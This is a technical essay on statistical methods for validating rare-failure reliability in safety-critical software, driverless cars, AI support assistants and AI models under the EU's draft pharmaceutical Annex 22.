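Redundancy is another possible shortcut. If two separately written programs each fail on one input in 10,000, and they fail independently, both fail together on only one in 100 million. But both programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. Suppose all the failures fall on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each program fails 1% of the time, independently of the other. Each program still fails on one input in 10,000 overall, but both fail together on one in a million, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent across all inputs. Measuring how often they fail together again requires enough samples to detect a rare failure.

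Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what a record without failures should lead an observer to believe. Suppose a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and the observer started with no opinion about its failure rate. Under their model of such ignorance, the probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Establishing the same chance for a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. Anyone who claims more from a short test is relying mostly on what they believed about the program before the test.

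Littlewood and Strigini find the usual evidence for that belief weak. Their formula gives a team whose last ten products all met the requirement an 11/12 chance of meeting it with the next one, which leaves about an 8% chance of missing it. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but they expect the gain to be modest.

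Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the wider system so that it doesn't depend on such reliable software. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability required. Aviation's software standard instead set out good development practice without a numerical failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice doesn't show that a product meets the requirement.

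Readers often think the paper set a fixed limit on the reliability that can be validated, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say they did not set one and that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. They also acknowledge that faster, cheaper computers have made much longer tests feasible.

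### What evidence from outside the test can add

Conservative Bayesian inference combines test results with other evidence without overstating that evidence. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. Few assessors can justify a whole distribution, and when a test has few or no failures, its arbitrary parts can determine the answer. In the conservative version, the assessor states only beliefs they can defend, and the method calculates the lowest confidence given by any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs.

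Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to driverless cars. Before road testing, the assessor states a probability $\theta$ that the car already meets an engineering goal $\epsilon$, which is a much lower failure rate than the limit $p$ that the test has to demonstrate. With no failures in $n$ miles, the worst case is a car that either only just meets the goal or only just exceeds the limit. The probability that the failure rate is within the limit is then at least

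$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

As the miles accumulate, $(1-p)^n$ shrinks faster than $(1-\epsilon)^n$, so the formula gives more and more weight to the safer possibility.

Their benchmark was a calculation that the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published in 2016. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 3 divided by $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, or 275 million, miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. Zhao and colleagues assumed an engineering goal of making the cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. They calculated the mileages for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the same formula gives the rest of this table. The last column applies the formula to a support assistant with a 1% limit and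 a goal of 0.01%.

| Prior confidence that the system meets its goal | Miles without a fatality | Conversations without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 517 |
| 50% | 273 million | 296 |
| 90% | 69 million | 76 |
| 95% | none | none |
| Rule of three, with no prior | 275 million | 299 |

The required mileage depends mostly on the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who is already 90% sure the goal is met needs a quarter of RAND's mileage, and one who is 95% sure needs no test. The argument then rests more on the reasons for that prior confidence than on the test results.

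Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on the record of similar systems that passed similar verification. They also cite safety mechanisms simple enough for engineers to check by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. The support assistant's equivalent is the ordinary access controls that prevent it from changing an account. Engineers could verify those controls and so justify high confidence that it will make no unauthorised changes. This would not show how often the assistant gives wrong billing advice, so the assessor would need a track record of similar assistants to estimate that.

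Even with a strong prior, no amount of testing can support a claim that the failure rate is below the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. One failure can also sharply reduce confidence. With one fatality, the binomial bound requires 1.15 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, while Zhao and colleagues' method requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. In their worst case, a car that meets its goal almost never kills anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet it.

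Updates also reduce confidence. Suppose a first version has driven the 69 million miles that it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe as the first, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence it needs another 170 million. An assessor of a frequently updated AI service would have to repeat this calculation for every release.

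### Driverless cars reach RAND's number

When Zhao and colleagues wrote, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Three months earlier the total was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so at that pace it would have passed 275 million in early July.

To pass RAND's test, a fleet must reach the mileage without a fatality. One fatality would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and two to 578 million. Waymo's headline comparisons group fatal crashes with serious-injury ones, so they don't show whether Waymo has passed.

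The comparison with human drivers is also uneven because RAND's benchmark was a national rate, while Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so a crash during those miles could not have killed anyone inside the Waymo car.

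Less severe crashes are frequent enough to give much stronger evidence. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in its five main service areas, a reduction of 841. That implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with roughly 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance would typically move a count of 185 by about 7%, which is too little to explain the gap. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%.

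An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Extending these results to deaths requires assuming that whatever prevents injury crashes also prevents fatal ones. That is plausible for cars, because many fatal crashes are more severe versions of injury crashes. A similar assumption is much less plausible for a language model, because a rare disclosure of private data isn't a more severe version of a common mistake such as an unclear answer.

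Waymo calls its road data "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case to decide whether its cars are ready. The mileage could not have justified the first driverless trips, because the cars had to be on the road to accumulate it.

### When the judge is wrong

The sample sizes so far assume a judge that never makes mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that once computers make very long tests feasible, doubts about the judge become more important. When failures are rare, even a judge with a small error rate can make more mistakes than there are real failures.

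Suppose an assistant fails in one conversation in 10,000, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of good conversations. A million conversations would contain about 100 real failures and 10,000 false alarms. The measured failure rate would be about 1%, and it would hardly change if the assistant never failed. A zero-failure plan would be impossible to pass in practice, because the judge would wrongly flag about 300 of the plan's 29,956 conversations even if the assistant were perfect.

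The tester could measure the judge's false-alarm rate separately and subtract it, but even a check on 10,000 good conversations would have a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, ten times the failure rate in question. Having experts review every conversation the judge flags is more practical. At five minutes per conversation, reviewing 300 flagged conversations takes 25 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for the whole sample.

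Missed failures are more dangerous, because they make an unsafe system look safe and nobody rereads the conversations. If the judge detects a share $s$ of real failures, a test with no detected failures gives an upper bound of about

$$p_U \approx \frac{3}{s\,n}$$

If a judge catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. A tester whose judge flags no failures in 29,956 conversations can then claim only that the failure rate is below one in 5,000.

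To estimate $s$, a tester can give the judge 59 randomly chosen known failures. If the judge catches them all, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of failures like those. Using that figure in the formula barely changes the bound on the failure rate. But the bound and the estimate of $s$ each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined claim is guaranteed only 90% confidence. To keep it at 95%, the tester could make each statement at 97.5% confidence, which raises the 3 in the formula to 3.7 and the number of known failures to 72.

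Human judges miss failures too. Zhao cites a study of several families of language models in which people overlooked some wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. Using several judges helps only if they have different weaknesses, because agreement between them can't reveal a bias they share.

Sometimes the correct judgement can't be observed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a driverless car's planned manoeuvre. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't show the braking was necessary. An assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation, and the answer depends on the simulation. The same difficulty arises when a filter blocks an AI agent's action before it takes effect.

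Salako and Muhammad also show why a log should record the type of each failure. If it doesn't separate false alarms from missed hazards, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to interpret it cautiously.

A set of known failures can't measure how well the judge detects kinds of failure that nobody thought to include. To look for those, experts would have to read a random sample of the conversations that the judge passed. They would have to read 29,956 conversations without finding a missed failure to show that fewer than one in 10,000 contains one. This would take the same 2,500 hours that the automated judge was meant to save.

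## Design space: passing a range of operating conditions

An acceptance test covers only the conditions tested, so an operator who changes a setting has to test again. Drug manufacturers can avoid this by having a regulator approve a whole range of conditions, called a design space. An AI operator could similarly validate a range of conditions, but only if results at the tested conditions are a good guide to results at the untested ones in between.

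### What ICH Q8 permits

The term "design space" comes from Q8, a drug development guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017) defines a design space as the combination and interaction of input variables, such as the properties of raw materials, and process settings that the manufacturer has "demonstrated to provide assurance of quality". The manufacturer proposes the space, and a regulator assesses and approves it. After approval, working inside the space is "not considered as a change", but moving outside it is, and normally starts a new regulatory process.

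Under the guideline, a set of separately proven ranges is not a design space. Suppose a product passes at every temperature up to 40°C at normal pressure, and at every pressure up to 3 bar at normal temperature. It may still fail at 40°C and 3 bar together, because heat and pressure can speed up the same unwanted reaction. The manufacturer therefore has to study the settings in combination.

The guideline doesn't specify how much assurance is enough or how to calculate it. It also doesn't require manufacturers to find the edge of failure, the point beyond which the product no longer meets its limits.

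### Peterson's rule

John Peterson, then a statistician at GlaxoSmithKline, proposed a way to put a number on that assurance in Pharma Manufacturing's *What Your ICH Q8 Design Space Needs* (2010). The design space contains every combination of settings $x$ for which the next batch has a high enough predicted probability of meeting all its specifications at once:

$$\{x : \Pr(Y \in S \mid x, \text{data}) \ge R\}$$

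Here $Y$ is the list of quality attributes, $S$ is the region where all of them meet specification, and $R$ is the required reliability, such as 95%.

The manufacturer first runs experiments at varied settings and fits a model that relates the settings to the attributes. A Bayesian analysis then gives a distribution of plausible values for the model's coefficients. For each candidate $x$, a computer draws one set of coefficients, simulates a batch with its random variation, and checks the batch against every specification. It repeats this thousands of times, and the share of simulated batches that pass is the predicted probability.

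*Bayesian Approach to Probabilistic Design Space Characterization* (Kusumo, Gomoescu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of why uncertainty about the coefficients matters. An attribute $s = \theta d_1^2 + d_2$ must lie between 0.20 and 0.75, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are settings and $\theta$ is an uncertain constant with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.55. With $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = -0.5$, the best prediction is 0.50, well within the limits, but the probability of passing is only 38%. With $d_1 = 0.2$ and $d_2 = 0.45$, the best prediction is 0.49, but a pass is nearly certain because $\theta$ is multiplied by 0.04 instead of 1.

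Peterson applied the rule to an early-stage chemical synthesis with four factors: temperature, pressure, amount of catalyst and reaction time. The product had to meet limits on two isomers, one other impurity and overall purity. The best settings had only a 60% to 70% chance of meeting all four limits, so at $R$ = 95% the design space would have been empty. According to a later analysis of the same data, a larger experiment and 30% less process variation would have raised that chance to 95% or more.

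### Why overlapping averages are too generous

An older method models only the average of each attribute. The manufacturer keeps the region of settings where every average meets its limit. But individual batches vary around the average, so many batches made near the edge of that region will fail.

*Statistical Considerations in Design Space Development (Part III of III)* (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2010) gives a one-factor example. A drug may contain at most 1.00% of a breakdown product, and the average percentage is 0.72 + 0.57B, where B is the factor. At B = 0.49 the average is 1.00%, so about half of all batches exceed the limit. Using an interval that allows for variation between batches lowers the highest acceptable value of B from 0.49 to −0.08.

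The problem gets worse with each additional attribute. If two independent attributes each average exactly on their limit and vary symmetrically around it, a batch passes both with probability

$$0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

The overlap method would include that setting even though three batches in four fail. With five such attributes, about 3% of batches would pass. If two normally distributed attributes have a correlation of 0.5, a third of batches pass, compared with a sixth at a correlation of −0.5. Peterson's simulations account for correlation because they draw all the attributes of a batch together.

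For two independent, normally distributed attributes to have a 95% chance of both meeting their limits, each average has to be almost two standard deviations inside its limit. The overlap method requires no margin.

### A design space for the support assistant

For Zhao's billing assistant, a tester could begin with five factors at two levels each. All the levels and results below are invented.

| Factor | Levels tested | Who controls it | What the results could cover |
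|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English, Polish | Customer | Only these two languages |
| Document length | 1,000 and 10,000 words | Customer | Lengths in between, if failures change gradually |
| Retrieval setting | 3 and 10 passages per question | Operator | 4 to 9 passages, on the same condition |
| Temperature | 0.3 and 1.0 | Operator, if the provider allows it | Values in between, on the same condition |
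| Model version | Current version and its successor | Provider | Only these two versions |

The tester checks whether each conversation contains a serious failure and whether it scores at least 60 out of 100 for quality. At most 2.5% of conversations may contain a serious failure, and at most 10% may score below 60. Separate limits are better than one minimum probability of meeting both requirements, because a rule that 90% of conversations must meet both could approve an assistant with serious failures in 10% of them.

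Peterson's rule also needs a stricter form for this purpose, because a predicted probability shows little about how much evidence supports it. Suppose 18 conversations pass and none fails. An assessor who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would give the next conversation a 19/20, or 95%, chance of passing. But the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 15%. The tester should therefore keep only the settings where the upper bound for each attribute is below its limit.

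A full factorial plan tests every combination of levels, which gives $2^5 = 32$ combinations here, or 16 if the provider fixes the temperature. With 100 conversations for each, the test has 3,200 conversations. No combination could pass on its own results, because 100 conversations without a serious failure give an upper bound of 2.95%. The tester has to pool results across combinations, for example with a logistic regression, a model for the probability $p$ of a serious failure:

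$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1L + b_2D + b_3K + b_4T + b_5V + b_6LD$$

$L$ is 0 for English and 1 for Polish, and $D$, $K$, $T$ and $V$ code document length, retrieval, temperature and version in the same way. The last term, an interaction, lets the effect of document length differ between English and Polish. The factorial plan makes pooling efficient because each level of every factor has half of the 3,200 conversations.

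Suppose retrieval, temperature and version turn out to make no detectable difference. The tester can then combine their eight combinations, which gives 800 conversations for each pairing of language and length:

| Language and length | Serious failures | Upper bound (limit 2.5%) | Scores below 60 | Upper bound (limit 10%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 4 (0.5%) | 1.1% | 40 (5%) | 6.5% | Pass |
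| English, long | 8 (1%) | 1.8% | 56 (7%) | 8.7% | Pass |
| Polish, short | 8 (1%) | 1.8% | 72 (9%) | 10.8% | Fail |
| Polish, long | 40 (5%) | 6.5% | 120 (15%) | 17.2% | Fail |

A tester who changed one factor at a time would have approved all four pairings of language and length, because starting from short English documents and changing only the language or only the length keeps both estimates within their limits. If the two factors did not interact, the expected rate of serious failures in conversations about long Polish documents would be 2.0%, but the measured rate is 5%.

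Overlapping the estimates would remove that pairing and keep the other three. The upper bounds also remove short Polish documents, because 72 low scores in 800 conversations (9%) are not enough evidence that the true rate is below 10%. About 2,500 conversations with the same rate would be enough.

Testing several pairings also gives the assistant several chances to pass by luck. The tester can keep the total chance of a wrong approval within 5% by testing each of the four pairings at 98.75% confidence. Both English pairings still pass at that level.

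Pooling is the weakest step in this plan. The English conversations contain 12 serious failures spread over 16 combinations of the other settings. If five of the 12 occurred in one combination, such as the new version with ten passages, the failure rate there would be 5% and the pooled bound would not show it. Adding more interactions to the regression would help only if there were enough failures to estimate them. A model with every two-factor interaction has 16 coefficients, but the whole test has only 60 serious failures, 40 of them from a single pairing.

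If the pooling is valid, the operator can switch between three and ten passages in English without a new test. To stay inside the design space, the assistant has to hand Polish conversations to a person. A third model version would be outside the space, and a provider that replaces a model without warning can move the assistant out of it even if the operator changes nothing.

### What happens between the tested points

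Chemists can often predict what happens between the conditions they test because they know the equations governing the reaction. In *Probabilistic design spaces from small DoEs*, Overgaard, Papadakis and colleagues (2026) studied a reaction that attaches a side chain to a peptide drug. Seven equations describe how the amounts of the chemicals change, and the reaction rates vary smoothly with temperature and acidity. The product had to contain at most 2% of certain impurities and be at least 70% pure. Each requirement had to be met with a predicted probability of 97.5%, which guarantees at least 95% for both together, whatever their correlation. The team needed 13 experiments to locate the region of conditions that met these criteria, compared with 18 in a conventional plan. The difference is useful because one reaction can take 17 hours.

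No comparable equations predict how a language model's failure rate depends on document length. Fitting a smooth curve through results at 1,000 and 10,000 words assumes that the failure rate changes smoothly between them. If the software cuts off documents at 8,000 words, the failure rate might jump at that length.

Small changes in wording are even harder to cover. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites work in which minor changes to the wording of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5% to 20%. A test of one phrasing is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to another with the same meaning.

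In chemistry, chromatography separates the compounds in a mixture so that each appears as a peak at a different time. Quality depends on the distance between the two closest peaks, which can also change abruptly when a different pair becomes the closest. In *A Bayesian Design Space for analytical methods based on multivariate models*, Lebrun, Boulanger and colleagues (2012) modelled the time at which each peak appears, which varies smoothly, and used those times to calculate the distance. The nearest equivalents for a language model are its token probabilities, but some providers withhold them, and nobody has shown that they vary smoothly with wording.

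A better solution is to treat wording as noise instead of as a factor. Peterson does this with variables that a manufacturer can't fully control, such as raw materials and humidity, by including their variation in the simulated batches. In the assistant's test, each conversation would use different wording drawn from real customer messages. The measured failure rate would then average over phrasings, so a sharp reaction to any one of them wouldn't matter. The test wording still has to resemble the wording in use, and the method doesn't protect against someone who searches for a phrase that causes a failure.

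For the other factors, the model's structure can be wrong. Kusumo and colleagues note that raising $R$ adds caution but also rejects settings that would have worked, and that the probabilities can still be misleading if the structure is badly wrong. Peterson also warns of lurking variables, which affect quality but aren't in the model. For an AI service, these could include server load or an unannounced update.

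The tester can check the interpolation with new conversations at untested settings. For example, the tester might run 119 English conversations with 5,000-word documents and six passages, and require no serious failures. Passing would bound the serious-failure rate at that setting, but the tester could still miss a jump in the rate over a narrow range of other settings.

### A probability model of the operating domain

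A design space defines the acceptable conditions, but to estimate the overall failure rate a tester also needs the operational profile, which describes how often each condition occurs in use. Engineers of driverless vehicles use the term operational design domain for the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as types of road, weather and times of day. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, assigns a probability to each kind of situation in the domain, so that testers can sample situations as often as they would occur in use.

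Real domains have too many combinations of properties to list a probability for each. Wiesbrock instead asks the modeller for the frequency of each property separately and a rough description of how the properties depend on each other. For a railway, the modeller might state how common urban, regional, freight and high-speed lines are, how common each degree of curvature is, and that faster lines tend to be straighter. An algorithm then finds a joint distribution that keeps the stated frequencies and follows the described dependence as closely as possible. For the support assistant, the modeller could state how common each language, type of dispute and document length is, and that business customers tend to send longer documents.

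The model should divide situations into finer classes until the failure rate is about the same throughout each class. Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically. If long Polish documents fail more often than short ones but are in the same class, a test that samples too few of the long ones will underestimate the failure rate.

Wiesbrock also gives formulas for the sample size, based on normal and Poisson approximations. For a 2.5% limit and a true failure rate of half that, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, one of them gives about 1,240 conversations. Another sets the sample size from the observed failure rate and the desired margin of error:

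$$n \ge \left(\frac{z}{d}\right)^2 \hat{p}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed failure rate, $d$ is the margin of error and $z$ is about 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a test finds no failures, $\hat{p}$ is zero and the formula requires no samples. For rare failures, a tester should use the Clopper-Pearson bound instead.

A system can perform well on average over the domain and still work badly for one group. In Wiesbrock's example, the requirement is to miss at most one person in 100 million on a railway track. A system might miss one light-skinned person in 10 billion but two dark-skinned people in 100 million. With equal numbers in each group, the average would just about meet the requirement. Wiesbrock concludes that each group has to meet the limit separately. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300 million tests per group without a miss. The support assistant has the same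 problem. If long Polish documents made up 5% of use and short English ones 60%, the overall rate of serious failures could be about 0.9%, even though the rate for long Polish documents was 5%.

The evidence for the method is still limited. The AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary version to generate simulated scenes for testing obstacle detection on railways. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough probability models gave better results than choosing combinations without regard to their frequency. The paper's railway model uses assumed values for many frequencies and ignores that cars slow down near crossings, so the accuracy of any bound calculated from it depends on those assumptions.

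### Levy and Perl's certificate

Under Q8 the manufacturer proposes the design space, whereas Levy and Perl would have a public authority set the terms before testing begins. The authority fixes an acceptable failure probability, $\delta$, and an input region, $\varepsilon$, of variations the system must tolerate, such as glare on a camera or changes of phrasing. A statistical check then calculates an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes only if the bound is no higher than $\delta$. After a material update, the developer has to repeat the check with the same limits.

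Fixing the acceptable failure rate $\delta$ before testing separates the judgement of how much failure to accept from the measurement of how often the system fails. It also stops a developer from choosing the limit after seeing the results. Levy and Perl compare setting $\delta$ to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. They argue that current AI laws require safety without specifying an acceptable failure rate, which leaves tests without a definite pass criterion.

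The check uses an existing method called RoMA. It takes an input that a classifier gets right, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and makes many randomly altered copies within the region $\varepsilon$. For each copy, it records the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, their mean and standard deviation give the probability that confidence in a wrong answer crosses a set threshold. An extension called gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin of error.

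The normality assumption lets RoMA estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the sample. If the threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, the chance of crossing it is about one in a billion under a normal distribution. Under a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same mean and standard deviation, the chance is about one in 3,500 because the tails are heavier. A thousand scores contain little information about values that far out, so passing a normality test can't justify the one-in-a-billion estimate.

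When researchers replaced single characters in sentences to imitate typing errors, language models' confidence scores often failed even the normality test, including after transformation. Levy and Perl accept that the method can't issue a formal certificate in such cases. In one comparison with exact counts, RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values of around 94%. That is accurate enough for a limit of several percent, but the error is more than a million times larger than a limit of one in a billion.

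One suggested fallback is to change the input region to one where the scores are normally distributed, for example by replacing words with near-synonyms instead of adding typing errors. But customers make typing errors, and the resulting certificate wouldn't cover inputs that contain them. The other fallback, checking every possible input in the region, is impractical for large models. RoMA also requires a confidence score for each possible answer, and an assistant that writes free text has no fixed list of answers.

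Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but this is a proof of concept without test data. The margin of error in their method, gRoMA, comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For a limit of one failure in a billion images at 99% confidence, gRoMA would require about 2.3 billion billion images without a failure, while a zero-failure plan based on the binomial distribution needs 4.6 billion. The hourly limit would be stricter, because the system processes many images an hour.

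An authority could keep the first stage of the scheme and replace the second with a simpler test. For the billing assistant, it would set the 2.5% limit and require conversations that include customers' ordinary typing errors. The tester would count serious failures and calculate a Clopper-Pearson bound, which doesn't require normally distributed scores or access to the model's confidence. The smallest test that could pass is 119 conversations with no serious failures.

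## What drug regulators accept from variable processes, people and models

Drug regulators have long accepted variable processes and fallible human inspectors, provided the manufacturer measures how well they perform. The European Union is now deciding whether to accept AI models on similar terms. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of drug inspectorates, opened a consultation on Annex 22, a draft manufacturing rule on AI. The draft contains most of what a good acceptance test needs, but it excludes models with varying outputs from the most important uses. A rule like this is evidence of what inspectors will accept, but not that a model which passes will do less harm.

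### What Annex 22 requires of a test

The annex would join the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards that drug factories must meet. It covers critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. One example would be a model that examines photographs of filled vials and rejects defective ones.

Under PIC/S's *Annex 22*, the manufacturer describes the model's task and all the common and rare variations in its inputs. This description is close to an operational profile, but it doesn't have to include how often each variation occurs. Where relevant, the manufacturer also divides the inputs into subgroups, for example by factory, equipment or type of defect. An expert in the process sets the acceptance criteria, which can differ between subgroups, and the company approves them before testing starts.

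The test set and each subgroup must be large enough to calculate the results with "adequate statistical confidence". PIC/S gives no confidence level or formula, so the manufacturer has to choose both. Suppose the model must detect at least 95% of each of four kinds of defect, and the manufacturer chooses 95% confidence. The smallest test that can show this uses 59 defective vials of each kind, or 236 in all, and the model must detect every defect. If one kind of defect occurs in one vial in 10,000, finding 59 natural examples means checking about 590,000 vials. PIC/S discourages generated test data, so the manufacturer can't easily use synthetic images instead.

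The test data must also be independent of the data used to build the model. If the company splits test data off from a common pool, developers must never have had access to the test portion, and the company must log who opens or changes it. Staff who have seen the test data should not help train the model. In a company too small for that, they may do so only alongside a colleague who hasn't seen it. To address the problem of an unreliable judge, the draft requires the correct answers attached to the test data to have a "very high degree of correctness", which PIC/S suggests checking with several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests.

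A test set that includes every rare variation will usually contain a larger share of difficult cases than production does. The manufacturer therefore has to reweight the results to estimate the failure rate in use, as in Zhao's example of an over-sampled type of dispute.

### No worse than the process it replaces

PIC/S also wants the acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces, so the manufacturer must know how well that process works. This comparison gives a reason for the limit, which many AI tests lack. An operator could defend a limit such as Zhao's 2.5% by showing that human agents make serious errors in 2.5% of billing conversations, as long as the same judge scores the human agents and the AI.

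The draft leaves open whether the model's estimated performance has to meet the criterion or whether its confidence bound does. Suppose human inspectors miss 10% of defective vials and the model is tested on 100 of them:

| Rule for passing | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at a true miss rate of 12% | At 10% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate no higher than 10% | 10 | 33% | 58% | 99% |
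| 95% upper bound no higher than 10% | 4 | 1% | 2% | 44% |

Under the first rule, a model that is worse than the inspectors passes a third of the time. Under the second, a model that exactly matches them almost never passes, so in practice a model must be clearly better than the inspectors to meet a "no worse" requirement. A larger test increases the chance of passing for better models but not for equal ones. To accept equal models regularly, a regulator would have to allow a margin, such as a miss rate up to two percentage points above the inspectors'.

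The human baseline is also an estimate, and companies can easily measure consistency when they mean to measure accuracy. In *When "Imperfect" AI Models Still Add Value In Pharma Quality*, O'Conner (2025) describes a model that categorizes deviations, which are departures from a factory's normal procedures. The model was right about 80% of the time, while human sorting was closer to 65% consistent across sites. O'Conner reports that people working with the model sorted deviations better and faster than people alone. But the 65% figure doesn't measure human accuracy, because sites can agree on a wrong category or disagree when one of them is right.

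Even if both figures measured accuracy, the comparison would depend on the number of deviations in each group, which O'Conner doesn't give. With 100 in each, the 95% lower bound on the improvement would be about five percentage points. With 30 in each, the results would be compatible with a model almost four points worse than the people.

### The ban on varying outputs

The PIC/S draft's central restriction is that companies should not use models in critical applications if they "might not provide identical outputs" when given identical inputs. It names generative AI and large language models among those excluded, and also excludes models that keep learning during use. In non-critical applications, a qualified person has to take responsibility for checking that a language model's outputs are suitable.

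The restriction allows models that express uncertainty. A vial classifier that outputs a 93% probability of a crack is deterministic if it outputs 93% every time it receives the same image. This repeatability lets an investigator replay a bad decision, and it means a tester needs to run each input only once.

A repeatable model is not necessarily accurate, however. A deterministic classifier that can't recognise a certain crack will miss it every time. The boundary between deterministic and nondeterministic models is also not always clear, because the rounding effects that alter a language model's token probabilities can occur in other neural networks. If an image's score is very close to the rejection threshold, the classifier could change its decision when the server processes the image in a different batch.

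Even without the ban, other requirements in the draft would be hard for language models to meet. PharmTech (2026) points out that manufacturers don't know what text these models were trained on, so they can't prove the test data wasn't part of it. The draft also calls for a record of the features behind each decision and, where applicable, a confidence score. But a language model's explanation may be generated after the decision, and its token probabilities don't measure whether a statement is true.

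The EU had not adopted a final text of Annex 22 by late November 2026. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* called it a consultation draft on November 4, and the same site's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* listed it among "works in progress" on November 25. In *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) aimed to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) show that by June officials expected publication in early 2027.

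The wording of the ban has not officially changed, but regulators have reopened the question. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to meeting notes from EMA (2026), and industry groups asked regulators to allow language models in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. Regulators at that meeting took no position. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that many commenters opposed banning a whole technology and preferred rules based on how a company uses and controls it.

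EMA then invited experts to a workshop on June 30 and July 1. In *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked how the annex could accommodate probabilistic models and what evidence would show that guardrails, the checks placed around a model, are reliable. It also asked whether there are critical decisions "where no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient".

### Qualifying inspectors and machines

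The blog of the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry body, carries one of the more developed objections to the ban, though ISPE doesn't endorse it. In *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP)*, Klimas argues that trained people don't always give identical outputs for identical inputs either. Factories manage this by defining good performance, testing each person on known challenges, retesting periodically and stepping in when performance drifts. Klimas would treat a probabilistic model the same way, while validating the surrounding software in the traditional way.

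The main precedent is the inspection of injectable drugs for particles, cracks and other visible defects. People and machines both miss some of these. Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner published a method in 1980 for comparing the two, and companies still use it to qualify automated inspection.

Inspectors examine every container in a test set many times, without knowing the earlier results. A container's rejection probability is the share of inspections in which they reject it. Containers with a probability of at least 70% form the reject zone, those below 30% the accept zone, and the rest a grey zone where people disagree. The machine then inspects the same containers repeatedly. It qualifies if its average rejection probability in the reject zone is at least as high as the inspectors'. The company also checks how often the machine rejects good containers.

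These invented results show a machine that would qualify:

| Vial in the reject zone | Rejected by inspectors | Rejected by the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Glass particle | 90% | 100% |
| Fibre | 80% | 95% |
| Crack | 75% | 60% |
| Average | 82% | 85% |

The machine has the better average but misses the crack 40% of the time, compared with 25% for the inspectors. Since a crack can let bacteria into a sterile drug, the manufacturer should set a separate criterion for cracks, which Annex 22 would allow.

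Inspecting each vial repeatedly gives a more precise estimate of its rejection probability. With 50 inspections, the estimate for a vial with a true probability of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. But inspecting one cracked vial more times provides no information about other cracks.

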